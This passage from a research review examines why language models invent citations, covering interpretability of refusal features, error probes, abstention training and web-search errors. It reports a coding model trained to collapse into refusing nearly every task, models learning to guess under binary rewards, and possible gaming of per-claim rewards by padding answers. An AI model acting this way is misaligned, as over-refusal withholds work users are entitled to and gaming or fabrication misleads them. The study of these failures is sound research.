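*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported conceptual claims. A reader who stops asking for references may therefore get fewer false ones but more unsupported statements, which are harder to check. The sample is small, and both explanations predict more false references under stricter demands.

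To separate the explanations, someone would have to change the reward during training and keep everything else the same. The experiment could start with three copies of one model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. All three would get the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but with different rewards:

- The first copy would earn extra points for references that look real, without any check.
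- The second would earn nothing extra for references.
- The third would earn points for references that exist and lose points for those that don't.

The researchers would then compare how often each copy fabricates and how well it follows unrelated instructions, such as word limits. If unchecked rewards cause fabrication, the first copy should fabricate more than the second even when both follow instructions equally well. If fabrication comes only from following instructions, the two should fabricate at about the same rate. The researchers could use the third copy to measure how well checking reduces fabrication, but not to identify the original cause, since a penalty for false references should reduce them under either explanation.

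The test would need some prompts that don't ask for sources. When a user asks for two citations, a rater may reward an answer that supplies them either because it seems to follow the request or because it looks well sourced.

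## The view that models cannot tell what they do not know

Penalties for wrong answers, better rewards and prompts that invite doubt can only help if something inside a model differs between a reference it has learned and one it is making up. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal to Kalai and colleagues, that a model has no access to any such difference. They claim that hallucination follows from how transformers work, so changing the tests or the rewards can't remove the cause.

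### The structural argument

On this view, pretraining teaches a model only which words tend to occur together. The model places "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" close together in its internal numbers because texts mention them together, and nothing connects those numbers to the actual people or city. The most likely continuation is usually true when the training text is plentiful, but when it is sparse, the model continues just as fluently and the result is an invention. Ackermann and Emanuilov list nonexistent references among the typical results.

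The argument's main claim is that a model can't distinguish an uncommon pattern from missing information, because both appear only as weak statistical support. For example, a chatbot asked for any good book on the French Revolution may give each author's surname a low probability because hundreds would do. If asked for a study of Ismail and Abdelkader, it may also give each surname a low probability, but because it has learned of no such study. The probabilities could look much the same, so a low one doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the information.

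On this view, saying "I don't know" is another pattern the model learns. A model trained on examples of the phrase will write it after requests that resemble those examples, perhaps questions about private individuals or future events. A request for a scholarly source on two nineteenth-century leaders looks more like the many history questions that have good answers. Better scoring could make a model write "I don't know" more often, but it couldn't teach the model which requests call for it.

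Ackermann and Emanuilov propose an external program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. They report that it let through no false answers to questions about US rivers and about philosophers. This is good evidence for external checking where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show whether the model has its own signal of what it doesn't know, because a program that passes only confirmed answers would stop false ones either way.

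They also argue that a transformer can't withhold an answer because it must always produce another token. But "I know of no such study" is also a series of tokens, and they accept that a model can learn to write it. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that the model has no usable signal for when to write it. Such a signal could work without the model understanding that it is ignorant, just as a smoke alarm works without a concept of fire because smoke and fire usually occur together.

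Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a related mathematical argument. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number outputs. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. But the proof counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, so a model that answered "I don't know" would be hallucinating too. The proof shows that no model can be right about everything, which leaves open whether a model can detect where it is likely to be wrong.

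The question involves three separate claims: a model contains a signal of ignorance, the signal is accurate on narrow topics, and the model uses it when it answers. The evidence that a signal exists is much stronger than the evidence that it would be accurate on a subject like Ismail and Abdelkader.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

Some early evidence comes from OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

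So the base model's probabilities carried information about whether its answers were correct, at least when someone supplied the options. Probabilities that predict errors are enough for deciding when to abstain, even if they reflect only patterns in text, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would argue.

The decline shows only that the final probabilities became less reliable after post-training. It is often taken as a sign that post-training damages a model's signal of its own ignorance, but that information might have survived elsewhere in the network, where a chart of outputs can't show it. Choosing among four options is also much easier than recalling a title, where nobody has supplied the right answer and there may not be one.

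### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, works internally. The researchers split the network's activity into components called features, each of which tends to become active in response to something recognisable, such as a famous person. They then traced which features strengthen or suppress others.

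They compared two questions, one about which sport Michael Jordan plays and one about Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognise. The mechanism they describe works as follows:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. This happens by default, whatever the question.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
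3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the features in the first two steps.
4. Once the apology is suppressed, features related to the topic produce the answer, such as "basketball" for Jordan.

When the model is asked about Batkin, nothing suppresses the apology, so it declines to answer. The researchers also gave Haiku the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport outside a conversation format, and it completed the sentence with "pickleball". That suggests that the tendency to decline comes from post-training.

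The researchers tested the explanation by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words that suggested uncertainty. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the features would have had no effect if the model didn't use them.

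The mechanism can fail when a model is asked for a paper. When asked to name one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in artificial intelligence, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku declined. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined that request too.

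Haiku's answer was a real work with the wrong author, so it wasn't a fabricated reference, but the same failure could produce one. Anthropic explains that recognising a name can switch off the model's default refusal even when it has no other useful information, and the model then produces something plausible.

The study covers only a handful of short prompts on one model, and the researchers chose cases where their method worked. They had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so the four steps can't be the whole mechanism. The researchers also leave open whether the features reflect anything more than a guess, based on the names, about what the model is likely to know.

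### Familiar and unfamiliar names in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic had already found a similar signal in models that anyone can download. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded the rest.

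Researchers found one pattern in each model's internal activity that appeared almost only for known entities and another that appeared almost only for unknown ones. Both patterns worked across all four types of entity. For example, the "known" pattern appeared for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" pattern appeared for the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined to answer some of them. When they added the "unknown" pattern to its internal activity, it declined nearly all of them. When they altered the model so that it could not produce the pattern, it declined far less often. They also added random patterns for comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The added pattern was also about twice as strong as the network's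 normal activity at that point.

The researchers had found these patterns using the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training made use of an existing signal. This counts directly against the structural argument that "I don't know" is only a phrase triggered by similar requests. In these models, declining also depends on an internal state that separates things the model can recall facts about from things it can't.

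Leaving out the entities in between made the separation easier, however. A harder test in the same study used only questions that chat models had answered, and measured how well the internal activity just before the answer predicted errors. In an earlier Gemma model, the best signal could pick out the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is useful but would miss many errors.

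### Two familiar names

Ismail and Abdelkader both appear in many histories, so a chatbot would probably recognise both names. Much less of its training text covers their dealings with each other. If the chatbot declines mainly when it doesn't recognise a name, each familiar name could suppress the refusal, and the chatbot could then invent a title.

This is an inference, because neither study tested a question about the link between two famous people. A model might also have features that respond to an unfamiliar combination of names, or to a request for an academic source. A simple test would replace Ismail with a minor Egyptian official of the same period whom the model doesn't recognise. If refusal depends on recognising the names, the chatbot should decline more often for the official, even when it knows of no dedicated study in either case. The researchers could also compare Ismail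 and Abdelkader with a pair whose dealings are well documented, such as Ismail and Lesseps. The model's internal signal should differ between the two pairs if it tracks knowledge of the link, but not if it tracks only the names.

### Asking who wrote it

Another approach checks whether a model gives consistent answers. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models each name 1,000 works across 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact words found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its titles, although the prompt asked for existing references.

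The researchers then asked the same model, in three separate sessions, who had written each title. A title was probably real if the three lists of authors agreed, and probably invented if they differed. The model also scored how much the lists overlapped, so the test needed no search engine or catalogue. For comparison, the researchers asked the model ten times whether each work existed.

GPT-4's answers about who wrote each paper distinguished a real title from an invented one about 88 percent of the time. Asking GPT-4 directly whether the paper existed did about as well, at 89 percent. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking directly. Neither method was effective for the smallest Llama 2 model. Naser's finding that citations a model repeats are more likely to be real also suggests that a model's answers can help distinguish real references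 from invented ones.

Someone outside the model has to compare the answers, as Ackermann and Emanuilov might object, but all the information in the comparison comes from the model. This contradicts their claim that nothing within the model can reveal when its answers are no longer well supported. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the problem may lie partly in how models generate text rather than in what they have learned.

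The test fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, all three times, credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title on exploratory data analysis, two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject. The opposite error also occurs when a model recalls a real title but not its authors.

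The test seems likely to make both errors in the case of Ismail and Abdelkader. If a chatbot invented "Abdel Kader at the Court of Cairo", it might credit the book to Churchill every time, because he wrote a well-known life of the emir. The test would then accept the invented book. If the chatbot named Kilali's real article on the canal, it might give a different author each time, because few other texts cite the article, and the test would reject it. This too is an inference, since the experiment covered only computer science.

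### Detecting errors in the network's activity

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 computer science references from nine models and checked each one against an index, with a web search for doubtful cases. They then fed the references from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, back into it and trained probes to predict from its internal activity which parts of each reference were wrong.

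Probes trained and tested on the same part of a reference ranked a correct item above an incorrect one between 81 and 92 percent of the time. Probes trained on one part and tested on another, such as authors and then titles, were right only 46 to 59 percent of the time. The network seems to contain several narrow signals of error rather than one that covers the whole reference. Naboulsi's general truthfulness probe did no better than chance on citations, and Naboulsi likewise treats such a result as a probe failing to carry over to a new task, not as evidence that the signal is missing.

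Some of these signals may have little to do with what the model knows. The probe for the year did best at layer 2 of 64, where the network has done very little processing. It may have learned only that models get some years wrong more often than others, which someone could also learn from a list of past errors. The probe for titles is more informative about fabricated references, and its best result, 89 percent, came in the final layer.

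Chen and colleagues measured activity on the words of the finished reference, so their probes show that a model's activity differs once it has written the false title, but not that a warning signal was available before it began writing the title.

### Accuracy on narrow topics

Even a good detector becomes less useful as the share of invented references rises. Suppose a filter catches 80 percent of invented titles and wrongly rejects 20 percent of real ones, which is roughly consistent with the results for GPT-4. The share of invented titles among those that pass is

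invented share after filtering = 0.2f ÷ (0.2f + 0.8(1 − f))

where f is the share that was invented to begin with. At GPT-4's rate of 46.8 percent, the filter reduces the share to about 18 percent. If 90 percent of a model's titles on some obscure subject were invented, 69 percent of those that passed would still be false.

This calculation assumes that the filter works equally well on every subject, and it may do worse on narrow ones. The tests of references covered computer science, a field with many papers online, and the tests of names used films, songs, cities and basketball players. None of them checked the signals' accuracy on obscure history.

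The structural argument is partly right, because even a better detector couldn't show whether a work exists. A model's internal activity can reveal at most that training left little trace of the work, and a real article in an Algerian journal may have left no more trace than an imaginary one. An internal signal could therefore support the statement "I know of no study", but not "there is no study".

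### Whether models use the signal

The interventions on Haiku and Gemma show that models use a familiarity signal when they decline to answer. Newer models also seem to abstain on roughly the right questions. In the SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini was far less accurate on the questions it would normally decline than on those it answered freely. If abstention were unrelated to what the model could answer, its accuracy should have been about the same on both. A learned pattern that separates questions this well is a usable signal, even if, as a defender of the structural view could argue, GPT-5-mini has only learned which kinds of question sound difficult.

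Other results show models failing to use information they have. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the internal patterns shifted its answers only slightly. GPT-4 also presented invented titles as existing works. When asked who wrote them, it gave inconsistent answers for many, so a follow-up question could have exposed those titles.

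The order of writing may explain part of this. Nobody can ask a chatbot who wrote a paper until it has written the title, and the activity that Chen and colleagues measured comes from words already written. To use either signal, a chatbot would have to draft a reference, test it, and discard it if it failed. Agrawal and colleagues describe their version of such a check as impractically expensive because it multiplies the number of requests.

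Chen and colleagues tried to use the internal signal with less computation. They identified a small set of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct whose activity predicted errors in particular parts of a reference. Strengthening those neurons produced more errors and weakening them improved accuracy, while switching off random neurons did not improve it. This suggests that the neurons contribute to the errors. But the experiment required a fixed number of references in a fixed format, so a model could improve only by getting more details right, not by leaving a reference out.

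## Can a model be taught to decline without becoming useless?

A model that declines every request never invents a reference, but nobody would use it. Training has to make a model decline when its answer would be wrong and still answer when it would be right. Many models seem to have internal signals that partly predict their errors. Researchers have tried to get models to act on these signals through worked examples, rewards and instructions in the prompt.

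Most of their tests use short questions with one checkable answer, and none asks for references. The results apply to references only by analogy.

### Worked examples of uncertainty

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the correct answer to each question, whether or not it knew that answer beforehand. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches models to guess. Their alternative has four steps:

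1. The pretrained model answers every question in the training set.
2. A program sorts the questions by whether the model got them right.
3. The researchers add "I am sure" to the correct answers in the first group and "I am unsure" to those in the second.
4. They fine-tune the model on both groups.

The trained model answers a question and then states whether it is sure. Three small models trained this way refused 87 to 99 percent of the time on three sets of unanswerable questions, which contained false premises or made-up concepts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models refused 1 to 35 percent of the time. A model that refused everything would also do well on this test, so the results show only that the training made the models refuse more often.

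Zhang and colleagues also measured whether models assigned more confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones, on a scale up to 100. On one set of questions from subjects outside the training data, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 with the new method, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with the new method, at 74.6 compared with 78.1.

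### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it less reliable on others. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and classed a fact as unknown if the model failed to produce it in 170 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

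As the model slowly learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell. The drop was largest when it was trained only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all. Its accuracy on test questions it could reliably answer before fell from 95.6 percent early in that training to 55.8 percent by the end.

This may help explain why Naboulsi found that fabrication rose most during supervised fine-tuning. If the worked examples cite books and articles the model never learned, it may learn to produce references even when it has none to recall. But Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers, so their results don't confirm that this happens with references.

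They also took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". Trained on the original answers, the model got 43.0 percent of test questions right. Trained on the replacements, it answered 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, or 36.3 percent of all questions. Per hundred questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones.

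Gekhman and colleagues describe earlier research that suggests why this works. A fine-tuned model's answer to an unfamiliar question resembles the answers it learned to give to such questions in training. If those were confident factual claims, it makes another one, and if they were "I don't know", it tends to abstain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding that names from newly learned facts become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

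### Rewards that separate abstention from error

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a fixed list of what the model knows. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. For comparison, they trained the same model with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else.

Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

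advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the binary reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. With three levels of reward, the abstention gets a higher reward than the wrong answer. If another group contains correct answers, they raise the average reward and can make abstaining less likely on that question.

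The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B performed on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when given no documents. The figures are percentages of all questions, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Binary reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
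| Three-level reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

Wei and colleagues made the comparison that Kalai and colleagues had not, and the binary reward eliminated abstention. This is good evidence that a model learns to guess when a developer uses right-or-wrong scoring as the training reward, but it doesn't show that leaderboards have the same effect.

R-Tuning does poorly in the table mainly because of the fine-tuning itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions alone reduced the share of correct answers from 40.1 to 28.9 percent, about what one would expect from Gekhman and colleagues' results. R-Tuning's abstentions lowered that share by only about 3 more points.

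The two methods differ more on unfamiliar kinds of question. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but the three-level reward also worked on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. It reduced wrong answers from 49.2 to 30.9 percent and left correct answers almost unchanged, at 43.8 percent. On a test of school mathematics, the model solved 83.0 percent of the problems before this training. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4 percent and abstained on 91.3 percent. With the three-level reward, it solved 84.6 percent and abstained on 2.7 percent.

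Zhang and colleagues described refusal as a general skill that transfers between tasks. In this case the tendency to refuse transferred, but the ability to tell when to refuse did not.

### How much to reward abstaining

With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and r for an abstention, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2

where p is the chance of being right. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG, this time with documents supplied. The threshold and the share of correct answers are calculated.

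| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0.5 encourages too much abstention. Compared with a reward of 0, it replaced about 6 correct answers and 4 wrong ones per hundred questions with abstentions. If those were the answers the model withheld, they had roughly a 63 percent chance of being right, as one would expect from raising the threshold from 50 to 75 percent. Whether that is too much depends on how harmful an error is. OpenAI's published rules don't settle this, since they are compatible with all three rewards.

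A much smaller reward for abstaining produced a much worse result in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. The model earned 1 point for a program that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed and 0.1 for abstaining. By the end of training, it abstained on 97.5 percent of validation tasks, solved 1.5 percent and got 1.0 percent wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, it abstained on all 400 tasks.

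The reward alone doesn't justify this. With no penalty for errors, the average reward for attempting a task equals the model's chance of solving it, so the model should attempt any task it has more than a 10 percent chance of solving. It actually earned about 0.11 points per task. In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues forced a differently trained version of the same model to attempt every validation task. It solved 42 percent, which would have earned about 0.42 points per task.

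The way GRPO scales rewards may explain the collapse. It divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so a lead of 0.1 on a hopeless task can count as much as a lead of 0.9 on one the model can solve. Suppose the model abstains in four of its eight answers to a task, and each of the other four has a 20 percent chance of success. Attempting earns twice as much as abstaining on average. But all four attempts fail 41 percent of the time, and in those groups each abstention has an advantage of 1. In the other groups abstaining has a disadvantage, but it is usually smaller than 1.

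Averaged over all possible groups, the update favours abstaining when the chance of success is below about 28 percent. When all eight answers are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. This explanation is an inference, and the collapse occurred in a single training run. Agarwal and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, which might have prevented the collapse.

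The problem might not show up in a score that penalises errors. If each wrong program deducted 1 point, the collapsed model would score about 0.5 per hundred tasks. The version trained with no reward for abstaining got 62.2 percent wrong, so it would score −24 at best.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided the collapse by training a second model to look for bugs and adjusting both models' rewards during training. The share of tasks with a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. When they then made the model attempt the tasks it would have declined, it failed 86 percent of them, compared with 58 percent of all validation tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 99 and 85 percent.

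The model had therefore learned to decline mostly on tasks it would have failed. It still didn't decline often enough on LiveCodeBench, where it gave wrong programs for 57 percent of the tasks.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of deciding in advance when a model should abstain, a developer can train it to state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

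1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true confidence. That leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't raise its expected score by giving a worse answer whose confidence is easier to state.

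Not every reward for accurate confidence has this property. Suppose the researchers replaced the squared penalty with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0, which is higher than the honest score whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

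Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with accompanying paragraphs, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1 percent with RLCR and 63.0 percent without it, but the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 without it. On six other sets of questions, the difference was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 without it, and accuracy was slightly higher with RLCR.

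A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to identify which answers to withhold. If it is right 62 percent of the time and claims 62 percent confidence in every answer, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues also measured how often the model they tested gave more confidence to a correct answer than to a wrong one. The rate was 69 percent on the original kind of question and 68 percent on the others, where chance would be 50 percent. Filtering answers by these scores would catch some errors and miss many.

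An advantage of RLCR is that the threshold can change after training. A librarian might want to see any title with at least a 30 percent chance of being real, while a student who won't check should see only those above 95 percent.

### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

Many recent models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, usually with a reward only for correct answers. Damani and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) as part of the evidence that such models hallucinate more than base models. Their own experiment suggests that the reward is a cause. On the six other sets of questions, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the base model's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR, which also trained the model to reason, lowered it to 0.21.

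The evidence is weaker on whether improving a model's reasoning makes it less factually reliable. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 sources and found none showing that a single change, with everything else equal, improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability. Developers usually change data, rewards and methods together, so comparisons between finished models can't separate the causes. The survey's standard is demanding, and the lack of studies that meet it doesn't show that the effect is absent.

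### Stating the payoff in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. A model that maximised its score would answer only when its chance of being right was above 70 percent. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and included principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

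After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to count how many right answers it had withheld. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4 percent of the questions. It withheld 63.6 percent of the answers it would have got wrong and still gave 80.8 percent of those it would have got right.

Telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked less well. GPT-5 mini answered only 29.0 percent of the questions and gave fewer than half of the answers it would otherwise have gotten right. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2 percent, another case of a model declining almost every question, this time without any training.

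The models didn't calculate from the payoffs when deciding whether to answer. In one test, the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, so GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99 percent sure. But it withheld about the same share of its wrong answers as before (47.4 percent, compared with 48.1). When the researchers raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still gave 67.7 percent of its right answers. It seems to respond to the suggestion that abstaining is worthwhile, and only loosely to the size of the payoffs.

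*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a staged prompt in which the model lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average rating is high enough. Across 11 models and 817 multiple-choice questions, wrong answers fell from 13.1 to 8.9 percent, and the models answered 87.6 percent of the questions. But Şenol classed 68.7 percent of the abstentions as lost value, apparently because the models could have answered those questions correctly.

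### Declining on the right questions

A model that declined at random would lose right and wrong answers in proportion to how often it gave each. A method that teaches models when to decline should lose fewer right answers than that. The table compares each of five methods with the closest version that rarely or never abstained. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and many of the figures in the table are calculated from the published results.

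| Method | Correct | Wrong | Right answers lost per wrong one avoided | The same, if abstentions were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" labels (Gekhman and colleagues) | 43.0 → 36.3 | 57.0 → 22.4 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| R-Tuning, as tested by Wei and colleagues | 28.9 → 25.8 | 71.1 → 39.5 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Three-level reward (Wei and colleagues) | 42.8 → 38.7 | 57.2 → 16.3 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
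| I-CALM with GPT-5 mini | 45.3 → 36.4 | 51.7 → 20.0 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Şenol's staged prompt | 86.9 → 78.7 | 13.1 → 8.9 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

All five methods do at least three times better than random abstention, so they do more than make models decline more often. The comparison is approximate for the training methods, because they also change the answers a model gives. It tests those methods only on questions similar to the ones used in training, and each prompt on only one set of questions. R-Tuning does well in this comparison, but the same R-Tuned model refused nearly all the school mathematics problems it could have solved.

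Şenol's method seems to lose a lot of right answers for the errors it prevents because the models already answered most of the questions correctly. It withheld about a third of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. If it did the same on a subject where only 10 of every 100 titles a model offered were real, it would withhold about 29 false titles and 1 real one. Declining does the least harm on narrow subjects, where a model has few right answers to lose, provided that its signals of ignorance still work there.

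The main experiments with TruthRL and RLCR used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots. Among the leading models, Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that a model can decline often and remain useful. Claude Opus 4.8 also declined often in the biomedical test, but that test can't show whether it declined the right requests.

### Partial answers

A chatbot that can't name a study of Ismail and Abdelkader can still describe their connection through the Suez Canal and suggest archives. Most of the methods above classify a reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, so they have no category for this kind of answer.

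Scoring each claim separately would make room for it. Suppose a reply contains three background facts, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and a title with a 10 percent chance of being real. A correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3:

| Reply | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Background and title | 2.4 − 2.6 = −0.2 |
| Complete refusal | 0 |
| Background without the title | 2.4 |

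The best reply omits only the doubtful title. If the reward required every claim to be right, the full reply would have less than a 9 percent chance of earning it, and the model would learn to refuse altogether. But a model could also raise its score by adding easy facts that nobody asked for, so the reward would have to count only claims that help with the request. Both Gekhman and colleagues and Zong and colleagues leave longer answers with several claims to future research.

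Another kind of partial answer gives the title with a warning, like R-Tuning's "I am unsure." A warning suits a question about a date, where an approximate answer may be useful. An invented title is not useful, and a reader may copy it into a bibliography without the warning. For references, a partial answer should leave out the doubtful title and keep the background.

Training a model to do this takes some requests that have a good answer and some that don't. If no study of the two men exists, every title the model tries is wrong, and GRPO will favour declining whenever the model declines in some of its replies. Too many such requests might teach the model to decline everything, as the coding model did. The developer would also need a way to check whether a title is real.

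## Does web search remove the problem?

With web search, a chatbot can look for a study of Ismail and Abdelkader instead of relying on what it learned in training. Search seems to make invented works rarer, but some still appear. A more common error is citing a real page for something the page doesn't contain.

### How a chatbot looks for a source

Retrieval means looking up documents and giving them to the model before it answers. For a request like the one about Ismail, it usually works as follows:

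1. The model either calls a search tool or answers straight away.
2. If it searches, it writes a query, such as "Khedive Ismail Emir Abdelkader relationship".
3. The search engine returns a ranked list of pages with short excerpts, and the model may open some of them.
4. The software adds this text to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations.

A false reference can enter at any step. A model that doesn't search is in the same position as the models in the biomedical test, which had no search tool. Switching on a search setting doesn't guarantee a proper search. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that researchers who enable search through an outside provider may not be activating the developer's full search tools.

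If the model does search, the engine may return pages that merely resemble the query. The query above could easily bring up Kilali's article on Abdelkader and King Louis-Philippe.

The model can also add details from memory after a successful search. For example, if a page gives only a book's author and short title, the model might add a publisher and year. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced claims in chatbots' answers back to the pages the chatbots had found. Support most often came from the link right after the claim, but this was true of only 30 to 46 percent of claims. Some claims matched none of the pages, cited or uncited, and these were less accurate than the others and may have come from the model's training.

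Even accurate copying can pass on an invented reference, because published papers now contain many of them, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues found.

Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, can go wrong at more steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a system in which several models pass notes to each other. In one case, the model that ran the searches made up a claim, a second model copied it into its notes, and a third put it in the final report. The report cited real articles about the US Space Force, none of which contained the claim. The second and third models had summarised their input faithfully, so a check of either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

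### Legal research tools

Some legal publishers have advertised their chatbots' citations as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products, and GPT-4 without search, on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. The table gives approximate percentages for the three products. Incomplete answers, which the last column excludes, are either refusals or correct answers without a citation.

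| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it gave so few complete answers. It could search articles by the publisher's own lawyers but not court decisions.

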